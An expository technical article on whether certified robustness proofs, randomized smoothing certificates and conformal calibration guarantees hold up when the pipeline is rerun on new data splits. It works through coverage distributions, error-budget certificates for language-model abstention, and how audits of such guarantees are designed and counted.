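# Reproducibility of certified robustness and conformal calibration guarantees when the pipeline is rerun on new data splits

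## What do robustness certificates and conformal guarantees promise?

Most machine-learning systems come with only a measured accuracy, but a few also come with a certificate, a statement backed by a proof or a statistical bound that the model meets a stated robustness or error target. Robustness certificates cover small changes to an input. An image classifier might come with a proof that no change below a certain size to a given photograph can alter its label. Conformal guarantees, which grew out of work that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began in the late 1990s, cover error rates. A diagnostic model might return a short list of conditions, with a guarantee that the list contains the right one 90% of the time. Related methods cap the error rate of a system that may decline to answer.

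To produce such a certificate, engineers typically divide a pool of data at random, train a model on one part, adjust its settings on another, and use the rest to certify and check it. Training is also partly random. Rerunning the whole pipeline on a new random split therefore produces a somewhat different model, and perhaps a different certificate or none. Whether that counts against the original guarantee depends on what the guarantee stated.

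### Stability around a single input

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a model give a different answer. Engineers can train a model to withstand known attacks, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke most of these defences. A certificate has to cover every attack of a given size, including those nobody has thought of yet.

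Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define a classifier f as locally robust at an input x, within radius ε, if it assigns the same class to x and to every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. They measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel. An ε of 2/255 therefore lets every pixel of an ordinary image change independently by up to two of its 256 brightness levels, which allows far too many images to test one by one.

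A neural-network verifier tries to prove that every permitted version of an input gets the same predicted class as the original. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower bounds on each unit's output over the whole region of permitted inputs. If the bounds at the last layer show that the original class always scores highest, the proof is finished. If they are too loose to show this, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer before the time limit.

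*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how α,β-CROWN performed on a network trained specifically to be easy to certify. The test used 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and allowed up to 1,000 seconds for each. At ε = 2/255, the network labelled 83.54% of the images correctly. For 66.04%, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN proved it stable; this share is called the certified accuracy. The tool ran out of time on another 6.58%, so the true share of correct and stable images could be as high as 72.6%. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that an attack exists.

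A verifier's proof involves no randomness. It covers one network and one image, and it stays true however the data are later used. It can be wrong only if the software has a bug or if the mathematics differs from what the computer does, and both happen. The competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one for α,β-CROWN (the count includes counterexamples that a tool claimed but failed to supply). Many verification algorithms model networks with exact real numbers, but networks run in rounded arithmetic. For an input at the edge of a class, the verdict may depend on numerical details of how the software executes the network.

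Exact verifiers could not handle large networks when Cohen and colleagues wrote, so they used a statistical method called randomized smoothing. It labels many noisy copies of an image, takes the majority label as the answer, and uses the size of the majority to calculate a radius within which the answer cannot change. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this gave a certified accuracy of 49% against changes roughly equivalent to moving one pixel by half its range. Nobody can compute the exact share of noisy copies that get the majority label, so the procedure estimates it from samples, 100,000 in their experiments, and uses a cautious lower limit. An unlucky sample can still produce a radius that is too large, but they capped the chance of that at 0.1% for each image. This chance comes only from the random noise, because the network and the image are fixed.

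Neither a proof nor a smoothing certificate shows that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They describe a classifier that gives every input the same label, so every input is certified even though the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct labels, but measuring it requires a test set with known answers, which a deployed system does not have.

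### Split conformal prediction

A conformal guarantee is about how often a model errs over many inputs, and it needs no access to the inside of the network. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and n labelled examples that the model has never seen, the calibration split. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, go through it for image classification:

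1. Freeze the model and choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the label y fits the input x badly. Their example is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of every calibration example, using its true label.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the budget, the highest error rate that the guarantee allows, and the brackets mean rounding up.
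4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration images and the allowed error rate is 20%. The formula gives ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score. If the sorted scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.83, the threshold is 0.58, and each set contains every label with a model probability of at least 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. If the model assigns an image probabilities of 0.48 for cat, 0.44 for dog and 0.08 for fox, the set is {cat, dog}. If it assigns 0.90 to cat, the set is {cat}.

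Such sets contain the true label 80% of the time because of how the new image's true score ranks alongside the nine calibration scores. If the ten images come in random order, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from lowest to highest. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the lowest eight of the ten, which has probability 8/10, leaving ties aside. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be large and uninformative.

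The formula uses n + 1 because the new image counts as one more member of the group. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. With ten calibration images, the eighth smallest score would give a coverage of only 8/11, or 73%, so the rule uses the ninth, which gives 82%. In general, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The argument depends entirely on the data being in random order, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines data points as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled pack, although each card depends on the ones before it. Dividing a fixed pool of data at random is like dealing cards, so exchangeability holds by construction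 in random splits, as *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) points out. It may not hold for a type of machine that was absent from the pool, or for next year's patients, and no number of reruns on the old pool can make it hold.

The 80% in the example is a marginal guarantee, which means it is an average over the random draw of both the nine calibration images and the new image. Once the threshold is fixed at 0.58, the share of future images it covers may be higher or lower than 80%, and with only nine calibration points it may be much lower.

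Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed labels to any bounded loss that can only shrink as the output becomes more cautious. One of their examples is a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, where the loss is the share of polyp pixels that the outline misses. The rule picks the least cautious setting for which

(n / (n + 1)) × (average calibration loss) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

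where B is the largest possible loss. In effect the last term assumes the worst about the one case that is still to come. The expected loss on that case is then at most α. With 1,000 calibration images and a budget of 10%, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average kept to the budget. A large number of the individual splits will have exceeded it, and that is no contradiction.

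The guarantee requires a loss that never rises as the output grows more cautious. Without this condition, the rule can exceed its risk limit by a wide margin. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the condition makes the chosen setting stable when one data point is left out, and that this stability is enough to control the risk. Other stable procedures can therefore have the same kind of guarantee.

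### Certifying an error budget

An average over calibration draws is of limited use to someone who has calibrated one system and is about to deploy it. A high-probability guarantee is more useful in that case. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a guarantee that the chosen system's true error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data. Here δ is the chance the user will accept of a draw that leads to an error rate above α, typically something like 10%.

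Learn then Test checks each setting in a list of candidates. It assumes that the setting's error rate is over budget and computes a p-value, which measures how surprising the calibration results would be under that assumption. A setting passes if its p-value is small enough. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that an over-budget setting passes by chance, so longer lists need a stricter threshold. The simplest correction for N candidates requires a p-value of at most δ/N. The user may deploy any setting that passes, but if none do, there is no certificate.

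The method does not need a loss that shrinks steadily. This matters for systems that may abstain, because the error rate among the answered inputs can go up or down as the system answers more of them. (The share of inputs that a system answers is its answer rate. Many papers call this coverage too, which invites confusion with the coverage of prediction sets.)

If data are plentiful, a simpler method is to choose the threshold on one split and test only that threshold, unchanged, on another. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) does this for language models that should stay silent when a question has no answer or when their answer would be wrong. It allows a model to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to let through at most 50% of its wrong answers. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with 90% confidence.

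For the model Gemma 2 2B, the certification split contained 41 unanswerable questions and the frozen threshold let through none of them. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest true rate at which a count this low would still turn up 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of 41 questions without an error is (1 − p)^41. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41), or about 0.07. That is well under 0.15, so the unanswerable-question budget passes. (For k errors among n questions, the bound is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.)

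To be certified, a policy must also meet the wrong-answer budget. A policy based only on the model's confidence in its answer let through none of 22 wrong answers, with a bound of 0.13, and was certified. A policy with separate thresholds for confidence and answerability let through 7 of the 22. Its bound of 0.52 was just above the limit, so the procedure did not certify it.

A single answer can decide whether a model gets a certificate. Qwen2.5-3B answered one of the 28 unanswerable questions in its certification split. The observed rate was 3.6%, but the upper bound was 16%, so the model got no certificate under any of the policies. If it had abstained on that question, the bound would have been about 10%, well within budget. Rerunning the pipeline on a new split changes which 28 questions the model is tested on.

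A refused certificate also doesn't show that a system is over budget. Wagner ran a similar test on CREPE, a set of real user questions, some of which rest on a false premise. Qwen2.5-14B answered 8 of 77 false-premise questions in the certification split, which put the bound at 0.18, too high for a certificate. On the test split it answered 6 of 91, or 6.6%, less than half the budget.

Choosing and certifying a threshold on the same data requires more calibration inputs. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 candidate thresholds, an error budget of 10% and a δ of 10%, a threshold needs 73 answered calibration inputs with no errors to be certified by the Clopper-Pearson bound. The same formula gives 22 for one threshold fixed in advance, but choosing that threshold requires a separate split. Some practitioners skip the bound and keep any threshold whose observed error rate is under budget.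 These thresholds are not certified, so if one exceeds its budget, that does not show that a theorem has failed.

### What the probability ranges over

| Guarantee | What it states | What is random | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's proof | No change within ε alters this network's label for this input | Nothing | Software bug, rounding |
| Randomized smoothing | No change within the radius alters the majority label for this input | The sampled noise | Unlucky noise |
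| Budget certificate (Learn then Test, or a frozen threshold with a Clopper-Pearson bound) | This system's error rate is at most α | The calibration draw | Unlucky draw, with probability at most δ; new data from a different source |
| Split conformal prediction, conformal risk control | The error is at most α on average | Calibration data and test point together | Data not exchangeable |

A rerun on new data splits redraws the data and, if it includes training, the network. A verifier's proof or a smoothing certificate applies to a fixed network and fixed data, so results for a new network cannot refute it. For budget certificates and conformal guarantees, the stated probability is over the random draw of calibration data, so repeated splitting is a natural way to test them.

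### Four splits and three meanings of "reproducible"

The full pipeline for a budget certificate uses four disjoint data splits. The training split is used to fit the model or the score, the tuning split to choose the threshold, the certification split to test the frozen threshold against its budget, and the test split to check the result. Conformal methods use a calibration split in place of the tuning and certification splits. Wagner used all four splits on CREPE, but on his other dataset, SelfAware, he trained the score on the tuning split. The certificate is still valid because the certification questions remain unseen until the frozen threshold is tested.

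A resplit is a new random division of the same data pool. A full rerun repeats training, tuning and certification on the new division. Keeping the trained model and reshuffling its stored scores takes much less compute, but leaves out any variation from training.

People who ask whether a guarantee "reproduced" after a full rerun may mean any of three questions. One is whether the certificate is true, meaning that the system it describes stays within its budget, or that the label does not change. Le and Cao trained ten networks per dataset that differed only in random seed, and ran a verifier on each. A proof about one of those networks holds regardless of what the verifier finds for the other nine.

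A rerun may also fail to issue a certificate. This is a serious problem for budget certificates. For example, a single question was enough to prevent Qwen2.5-3B from being certified. The problem hardly arises for split conformal prediction, which always returns a set. If there are too few calibration points for the budget, the set contains every possible label.

None of the guarantees described above ensures that a rerun gives the same predictor, with the same labels, the same prediction sets and the same questions left unanswered. Two reruns can both have valid certificates for the same 15% budget and still produce predictors that answer different questions.

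## How much does a conformal guarantee vary when the calibration data are redrawn?

A conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so realized coverage, the share of unlimited new data whose true answer falls inside the prediction sets, can differ from one calibration set to the next. For split conformal prediction, an exact formula gives the spread of realized coverage when the trained model and the score stay fixed and only the calibration examples are redrawn. This spread is the same for every model and dataset, as long as scores do not tie.

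### The distribution of realized coverage

Let F(q) be the probability that a new example, scored with its true label, has a score of at most q. A threshold of q then covers a share F(q) of new data. If the examples are independent and their scores have a continuous distribution, applying F to the n calibration scores gives n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, whatever that distribution is. The conformal threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, so realized coverage is the k-th smallest of these n uniform draws.

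The k-th smallest draw lies below t exactly when at least k of the n draws do, and the number of draws below t follows a binomial distribution. Differentiating that binomial probability gives a density proportional to t^(k−1) × (1 − t)^(n−k), which is a beta distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates, who credit the result to Vovk, write it as

realized coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

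and the brackets mean rounding down. The mean is 1 − l/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α. The standard deviation is close to √(α(1 − α)/n), so halving the spread takes four times as much calibration data.

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration examples, l is 100 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 0.900 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. About 2% of calibrations give coverage below 88% on new data, and about 1% give coverage above 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider this good enough for most purposes. With 100 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.030, and 5.5% of calibrations give coverage below 85%. The earlier example with nine images and an 80% target gives Beta(8, 2), under which 7% of calibrations give coverage below 60%.

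At n = 1,000, about 48% of calibrations give less than 90% coverage. The threshold is the 901st smallest calibration score, so coverage falls short whenever 901 or more of the scores lie below the true 90% point. The expected number below that point is 900, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. This is consistent with the marginal guarantee, which only requires coverage to average at least 90% over calibrations. Someone who reran a correct implementation many times and counted every result under 90% as a violation would report a violation rate of nearly one half.

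No such universal formula exists for the more general losses of conformal risk control, such as the share of polyp pixels missed. Their spread across calibration draws depends on how much the loss varies between images.

### What a high-probability guarantee costs

A high-probability guarantee limits these shortfalls to a fraction δ of calibrations. Angelopoulos and colleagues get this guarantee by running ordinary split conformal prediction with a lower error level α′, chosen so that a Beta((1 − α′)(n + 1), α′(n + 1)) variable falls below 1 − α with probability δ. With 1,000 calibration examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, α′ is 8.8% and the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 913th. This raises average coverage to 91.2% and makes the prediction sets somewhat larger.

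The table gives the same calculation for three calibration sizes, all with a 90% target.

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of realized coverage | Calibrations below 90% | Level that one calibration in ten falls below | Budget α′ needed for δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 45% | 86.2% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 48% | 88.8% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | just under 50% | 89.6% | 9.6% |

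More data makes the shortfalls smaller but hardly any rarer. Only the stricter budget makes them rare.

With the same target and δ, the minimum sample size is again 22, as it was for certifying a single frozen threshold with no observed errors. With fewer examples, a threshold set at the largest calibration score is still too low more than 10% of the time, so keeping the guarantee requires returning every possible label.

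Very small failure allowances combined with tight tolerances require many calibration samples. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) study predictions of where a physical system can move, and they set the failure allowance δ at one in a billion. With a 5% error budget, they needed 1,047 calibration samples to keep realized coverage within five percentage points of 95%, and 72,347 to keep it within half a point. They also stress that the user must fix the error budget before seeing the calibration results.

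The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability, but for the high-probability guarantee on individual calibrations, Angelopoulos and colleagues make the stronger assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a fixed pool of 1,001 examples is shuffled and the first 1,000 are used for calibration. The data are exchangeable, and the last example is covered in 90% of shuffles. But the first 1,000 determine the last one, so its coverage given those 1,000 is either 0 or 1.

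### Bounds for groups, and full conformal prediction

Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, studies coverage given the calibration sample actually drawn. He starts from a bound by Vovk: with probability at least 1 − δ, realized coverage is at least 1 − α − γ, where γ = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). This γ is the same for every budget, which is wasteful when α is small. Duchi's own bound replaces it with

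γ = 4 ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √( (4 ln(1/δ)/(3n))² + 2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ)/n ).

At n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, Vovk's bound guarantees 86.6% coverage and Duchi's guarantees 87.6%. Duchi omits the "+1" correction, so his threshold is the 900th smallest score, for which the exact beta calculation gives 88.7%. Duchi's improvement over Vovk's bound matters more when α is small. At α = 0.01, Vovk's bound allows an error rate of 4.4% and Duchi's allows 2.0%.

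For a single threshold the exact formula makes both bounds unnecessary. Duchi's method of proof is useful because it extends to thresholds that depend on the input, where the beta formula no longer applies. He fits such a threshold by quantile regression on d features, for example indicators of which groups an input belongs to. With high probability over the calibration draw, the error rate in every group G then exceeds α by at most about

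√( α × d ln n / (n × P(G)) )

times a constant, plus a smaller term, where P(G) is the group's share of the population. The product n × P(G) is the number of calibration examples expected from the group, so a small group has a much looser guarantee than the population as a whole. A known lower bound matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, which leaves little room for a better method of the same kind.

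Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, does not set aside calibration data. For each candidate label, it adds the new input with that label to the training data, refits the model, and checks whether the new example's score is unusual compared with the rest. This uses the data more efficiently and has the same marginal guarantee, but no general high-probability guarantee exists. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that whenever the inputs are continuously distributed, some score function makes full conformal prediction fail completely on a fraction of training sets that is nearly α.

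Angelopoulos and colleagues use a score that gives each input a whole number and adds these numbers over the dataset, wrapping around like a clock. The total over the training data alone determines whether a new example gets a bad score. With an allowed error rate of 10%, almost 10% of training sets yield prediction sets that miss every new answer, and nearly all the others yield sets that cover every one. Average coverage is still 90%. Nobody would choose this score in practice, and the researchers expect full conformal prediction to behave well with many ordinary scores. Their theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every score.

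### Twenty splits of eight exam subjects

The formula can be compared with an experiment in *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Three language models debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. In each of four rounds, every model stated a probability for each option. The score was one minus the average probability given to the right answer. For each of eight subjects, Wang and colleagues randomly split the questions into equal halves for calibration and testing, and repeated the split, calibration and test 20 times.

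Measured coverage varies more than realized coverage, because a finite test half adds noise of its own. Angelopoulos and Bates show that it follows a beta-binomial distribution. With m test questions, its standard deviation for one split is

√( l(n + 1 − l)(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 1)²(n + 2)) ).

Chemistry had 566 questions in each half. At α = 0.1, the formula predicts a standard deviation in coverage of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.25 from calibration alone.

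If no scores tie, this prediction follows from the random split alone. Coverage on the test half depends only on how the calibration and test scores interleave when sorted, and a random split makes every interleaving equally likely. Reusing the same questions in all 20 splits does not change this. Any departure from the prediction must therefore come from chance, ties or the implementation, and agreement with it is not evidence of how good the models are.

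The table compares the prediction with the reported results for a 90% target. Ranges run over the four debate rounds.

| Subject | Calibration / test questions | Predicted mean | Reported mean | Predicted standard deviation | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 675 / 676 | 90.1% | 89.6–90.1% | 1.6 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Physics | 649 / 650 | 90.0% | 89.5–89.9% | 1.7 | 1.3–1.4 |
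| Chemistry | 566 / 566 | 90.1% | 90.1–90.3% | 1.8 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Law | 550 / 551 | 90.0% | 89.6–90.0% | 1.8 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Engineering | 484 / 485 | 90.1% | 90.7–90.9% | 1.9 | 1.8–2.0 |
| Economics | 422 / 422 | 90.1% | 88.7–89.0% | 2.1 | 2.2–2.3 |
| Health | 409 / 409 | 90.0% | 90.1–90.3% | 2.1 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Psychology | 399 / 399 | 90.0% | 90.4–91.0% | 2.1 | 2.2–2.4 |

The reported spreads fit the predicted ones well. A standard deviation estimated from only 20 splits will usually be within about a third of the true value. Wang and colleagues report 64 such estimates, including a second set of results for a 95% target, and 63 fall within the range that should contain 95% of them. The one exception, Chemistry in the first round at 1.1 points, is no cause for suspicion among 64 estimates.

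Chance is a simpler explanation for the narrow spread than tied scores. Models tend to give round numbers when asked for probabilities, so some scores are probably tied. If a large block of tied scores sat at the threshold, nearly every split would give the same threshold, and the standard deviation for Chemistry would drop to about 0.9. But such a block would also push average coverage above 90%, and the Chemistry average is almost exactly as predicted.

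Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between Chemistry (1.3 points) and Economics (2.3 points) to the smaller number of Economics questions. Sample size explains only part of this difference, since the predicted values are 1.8 for Chemistry and 2.1 for Economics.

The Economics average is harder to explain. It should be 90.1%, with a standard error of about 0.46 points over 20 splits, but the reported averages are 2.3 to 3.0 standard errors lower. Ties can't be the reason, because they only raise coverage. Chance alone would produce a gap of three standard errors in at least one of eight subjects roughly 2% of the time. All four rounds are low, but if they all used the same 20 shuffles, a single unlucky batch could account for all of them. A small implementation error is also possible. More splits would settle the matter without rerunning the debates. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest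 at least 100 for checks of this kind, which would cut the standard error to about 0.2 points.

### Set size varies too

Two calibrations with similar coverage can still produce sets of quite different sizes. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, propose a measure for this. For a given calibration dataset D, let L be the average size of the prediction set over new inputs. They define set stability as the variance of L over draws of D:

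Var(L) = Var( E[ |C(X)| given D ] ).

A low variance means that the sets would have been about as large with a different calibration sample.

Unlike coverage, set size has no universal distribution. Its distribution depends on how many extra labels enter the set when the threshold moves slightly. In the last debate round of the MMLU-Pro experiment, tightening the error budget from 10% to 5% raised the average set size from 3.9 labels to 6.9 in Law and from 1.0 to 1.3 in Physics. A calibration that is one percentage point too cautious therefore adds roughly half a label in Law and a twentieth of a label in Physics.

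Min and colleagues prove that under regularity conditions the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for coverage. They measured it in a simulated regression problem with a 90% target, using a localized method that adapts interval width to the input. With 30 calibration examples, the average interval length was 5.19, with a standard deviation of 1.12 across 50 repetitions. With 500 examples, the standard deviation fell to 0.25. Average coverage was 90% in both cases, so reporting coverage alone would have hidden the difference. On real skin images, also with 30 calibration examples, the sets contained 2.3 labels on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

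To make the prediction sets more stable without collecting more labels, Min and colleagues borrow labelled data from a related task and add unlabelled data from the target task. In the simulation with 30 examples, this cut the standard deviation from 1.12 to 0.88 with a setting chosen from the data, and to 0.77 with the best setting found in hindsight. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the rule that chooses the setting has a tolerance. They set it at two percentage points, so a nominal 90% target guarantees an average coverage of only 88%.

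## How is a guarantee audited by rerunning the whole pipeline?

An audit repeats the calibration many times on new random splits and compares the results with the guarantee. It can either reshuffle the stored scores of one trained model or rerun the whole pipeline.

### Two audit designs

An audit by reshuffling has five steps:

1. Train the model once and freeze it.
2. Run it on a pool of labelled examples that it has never seen, and store the score and the loss for each.
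3. Shuffle the pool. Use the first n examples for calibration and the other m for testing.
4. Compute the threshold from the calibration examples, apply it to the test examples and record the results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few hundred times.

In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) drew 300 random splits from one image classifier's stored predictions on 10,000 photographs. Each split had 50 images for calibration and 16 for testing.

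A full rerun of a budget certificate repeats everything:

1. Pick a new random seed and divide the pool into training, tuning, certification and test splits.
2. Train the model from scratch on the training split.
3. Choose a threshold on the tuning split. If no threshold meets the budget there, record a refusal.
4. Freeze the threshold, count its errors on the certification split and compute the upper bound. Issue a certificate if the bound is within budget, and otherwise record a refusal.
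5. Measure the error rate and the answer rate on the test split.
6. Start again from step 1, keeping the refusals in the record.

Wagner reran the pipeline 100 times per language model, each time retraining only the small classifier that uses the language model's internal state to predict whether a question is answerable. This covers the whole pipeline for someone who builds on a downloaded model, but it leaves out variation from training the language model.

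| Source of variation | Reshuffling stored scores | Full rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples set the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Which examples test it | Yes | Yes |
| Which examples train the model | No | Yes |
| Random starting weights and training order | No | Yes |
| Which data pool was collected | No | No |
| Changes in the population after collection | No | No |

An intermediate design trains several models and reshuffles the data for each. In *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a method that modifies a recommender's list only as often as a budget for harm to users allows. They trained 90 models, using three kinds of recommender, six datasets and five random seeds for each combination, and evaluated every model on 40 splits. Because seeds and splits vary separately, this design can show how much of the variation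 in results comes from each.

### What reshuffling can prove

In the debate experiment, measured coverage followed a beta-binomial distribution because a random split makes every interleaving of calibration and test scores equally likely. Counting the interleavings gives the exact probabilities. Sort all n + m stored scores, assuming no ties, and mark n of the positions as calibration and the other m as test. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. If it covers exactly t test examples, it must sit at position k + t. Counting the arrangements that put it there gives

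P(t test examples covered) = C(k + t − 1, t) × C(n − k + m − t, m − t) / C(n + m, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

With four calibration examples, two test examples and a 60% target, the threshold is the third-smallest calibration score. When all six scores are ranked, the two test scores can occupy 15 different pairs of positions. Three of these arrangements leave both test examples uncovered, six cover one, and six cover both, so average coverage across the 15 arrangements is exactly 60%.

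The formula depends only on n, m and k, so an excellent classifier and random numbers would produce the same histogram of coverage. Comparing an audit's histogram with the formula therefore tests only the code.

Rerunning the pipeline on new splits is a good way to test code. Suppose a programmer forgets the "+1" in the threshold rule, with 100 calibration examples, 100 test examples and a 90% target. Average coverage drops from 90.1% to 89.1%. Coverage on a single split has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a test with 20 splits would usually miss the mistake. With 1,000 splits, the standard error of the average falls to 0.13 points, which makes the drop easy to detect.

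Reshuffling can't detect every mistake, however. If someone accidentally trained the model on the entire pool, the calibration and test scores would look too good in the same way. Coverage would still average 90%, even though it could be much lower on new data.

Stored scores also cannot replace a full rerun. A rerun moves examples between the training and calibration splits, and a model usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so the pool no longer has one fixed ordering. The distribution of coverage is still known in advance, unless scores tie or training or tuning used the calibration or test data. This is because the examples left after training are still divided at random between calibration and testing, so the same counting argument applies to the new model's scores. A full rerun that reports only coverage therefore adds little under those conditions. Retraining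 matters for the size of the prediction sets and for which labels they contain.

The argument stops working when the loss depends on more than the order of the scores. For example, the error rate among answered questions also depends on where the wrong answers fall in that order. A threshold can exclude the wrong answers if they all have the worst scores, but no threshold helps if they are scattered evenly. Two pools with identical scores can therefore have quite different violation rates, so auditing an error budget does provide information about the model and the data.

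### Violations per rerun and violations per certificate

Wagner counts a certificate as issued when a threshold chosen on the tuning split meets the budget and then, once frozen, passes its bound on the certification split. The certificate is violated if the error rate on the test split exceeds the budget. A rerun that ends in a refusal has no certificate to violate, so the violation rate depends on whether it is calculated over all reruns or only those that issued a certificate.

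The usual theorem bounds how often the procedure fails across all reruns. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) states such a bound for a system that must keep its error rate within α while answering at least a set share of inputs. Its procedure either certifies a policy or refuses. The paper calls the procedure valid if the probability of certifying a policy that breaks either requirement is at most δ. Refusals count as successes, so the theorem does not directly limit the share of issued certificates that are false.

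The two rates can differ widely. Suppose the certification split contains 77 unanswerable questions, as in Wagner's experiment on CREPE, with a 15% budget and δ = 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound then allows at most six errors. The table shows what would happen to three imaginary pipelines in 1,000 reruns.

| True error rate of the systems produced | Certificates issued | False certificates | Share of all reruns | Share of certificates |
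|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 910 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% in one rerun out of ten, 16% in the rest | 116 | 25 | 2.5% | 21% |
| Always 16% | 28 | 28 | 2.8% | 100% |

All three pipelines satisfy the theorem. The third never produces a system within budget, so the few certificates it gets are all mistakes. In general, the share of certificates that are false can be as high as δ divided by the issue rate, which is the fraction of reruns that end in a certificate. This limit is useful when the issue rate is high, but not when it is close to δ, because the limit is then close to 100%.

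Wagner compares the violation rate among issued certificates with δ, which is stricter than the theorem requires. In one case, 18 of 100 reruns produced a certificate and one of these failed on the test split, which is 5.6% of certificates but 1% of reruns. The 95% upper bounds on these rates are 24% and 4.7%, so the audit bounds the failure rate among certificates much less tightly than the failure rate of the whole procedure.

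Zhou and Wang calculate the violation rate over all runs. A run can count as a violation only if the system accepts at least one test input, so a system that abstains on everything counts as safe. They report no violations in 2,700 synthetic runs with certified rules, covering 27 combinations of rule, budget and base rate. In 15 of those combinations, the average answer rate rounded to 0.000, so more than half of the runs had almost no opportunity to produce a violation.

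Liu and colleagues ran a much larger audit on synthetic data, covering 1,024 settings with at least 1,000 replications each. Two of their methods had a proven guarantee, and neither produced a violation. A closer check of six settings, with 4,000 replications per method and setting, found no violations in 48,000 replications, which puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.006%. That total includes replications in which the method refused to certify, and refusals were common. The practical version of the method certified anything in only 8 of the 1,024 settings. Another method never issued a certificate and so also had no violations, but Liu and colleagues rightly don't count this as evidence of validity. They also ran the practical method in a setting where it certifies often. None of its 16,297 certificates was false, which puts the upper bound on the rate of false certificates at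 0.018%. This result is more convincing for someone holding a certificate, although it covers only one kind of synthetic problem.

Even this paper seems to mix denominators. Liu and colleagues state that all the intervals for the 1,024 settings use the number of replications as the denominator. With no violations in N trials, the 95% upper bound is about 3/N, so 1,000 replications should give 0.3%. But the largest bound they report for a single setting of a guaranteed method is 6.1%, which corresponds to about 48 trials. One method without a guarantee had 60,469 violations in more than a million replications, about 6%, but its reported upper bound is 100%. Both reported bounds make sense if the denominator is the number of certificates issued.

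### Noise in the test split

Simulations like these have a known true error rate. With real data, an auditor has to estimate it from a test split, and a small split often leads to the wrong conclusion about whether the guarantee holds.

Wagner's test split on CREPE contained 91 false-premise questions. With a 15% error budget, 13 errors (14.3%) are within budget and 14 (15.4%) are over it. If a system's true error rate is 12% and the questions are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The chance of 14 or more errors is then 19.9%, so about one test in five would show a violation even though the system's true error rate is within budget.

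The opposite mistake is about as likely. A system with a true error rate of 18% appears to comply in 21.9% of tests, because it makes 13 or fewer errors in them.

| True error rate | Chance of measuring more than 15% on 91 items | On 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.3% | Almost zero |
| 12% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| 15% | 50.4% | 48% |
| 18% | 78.1% | 99.3% |

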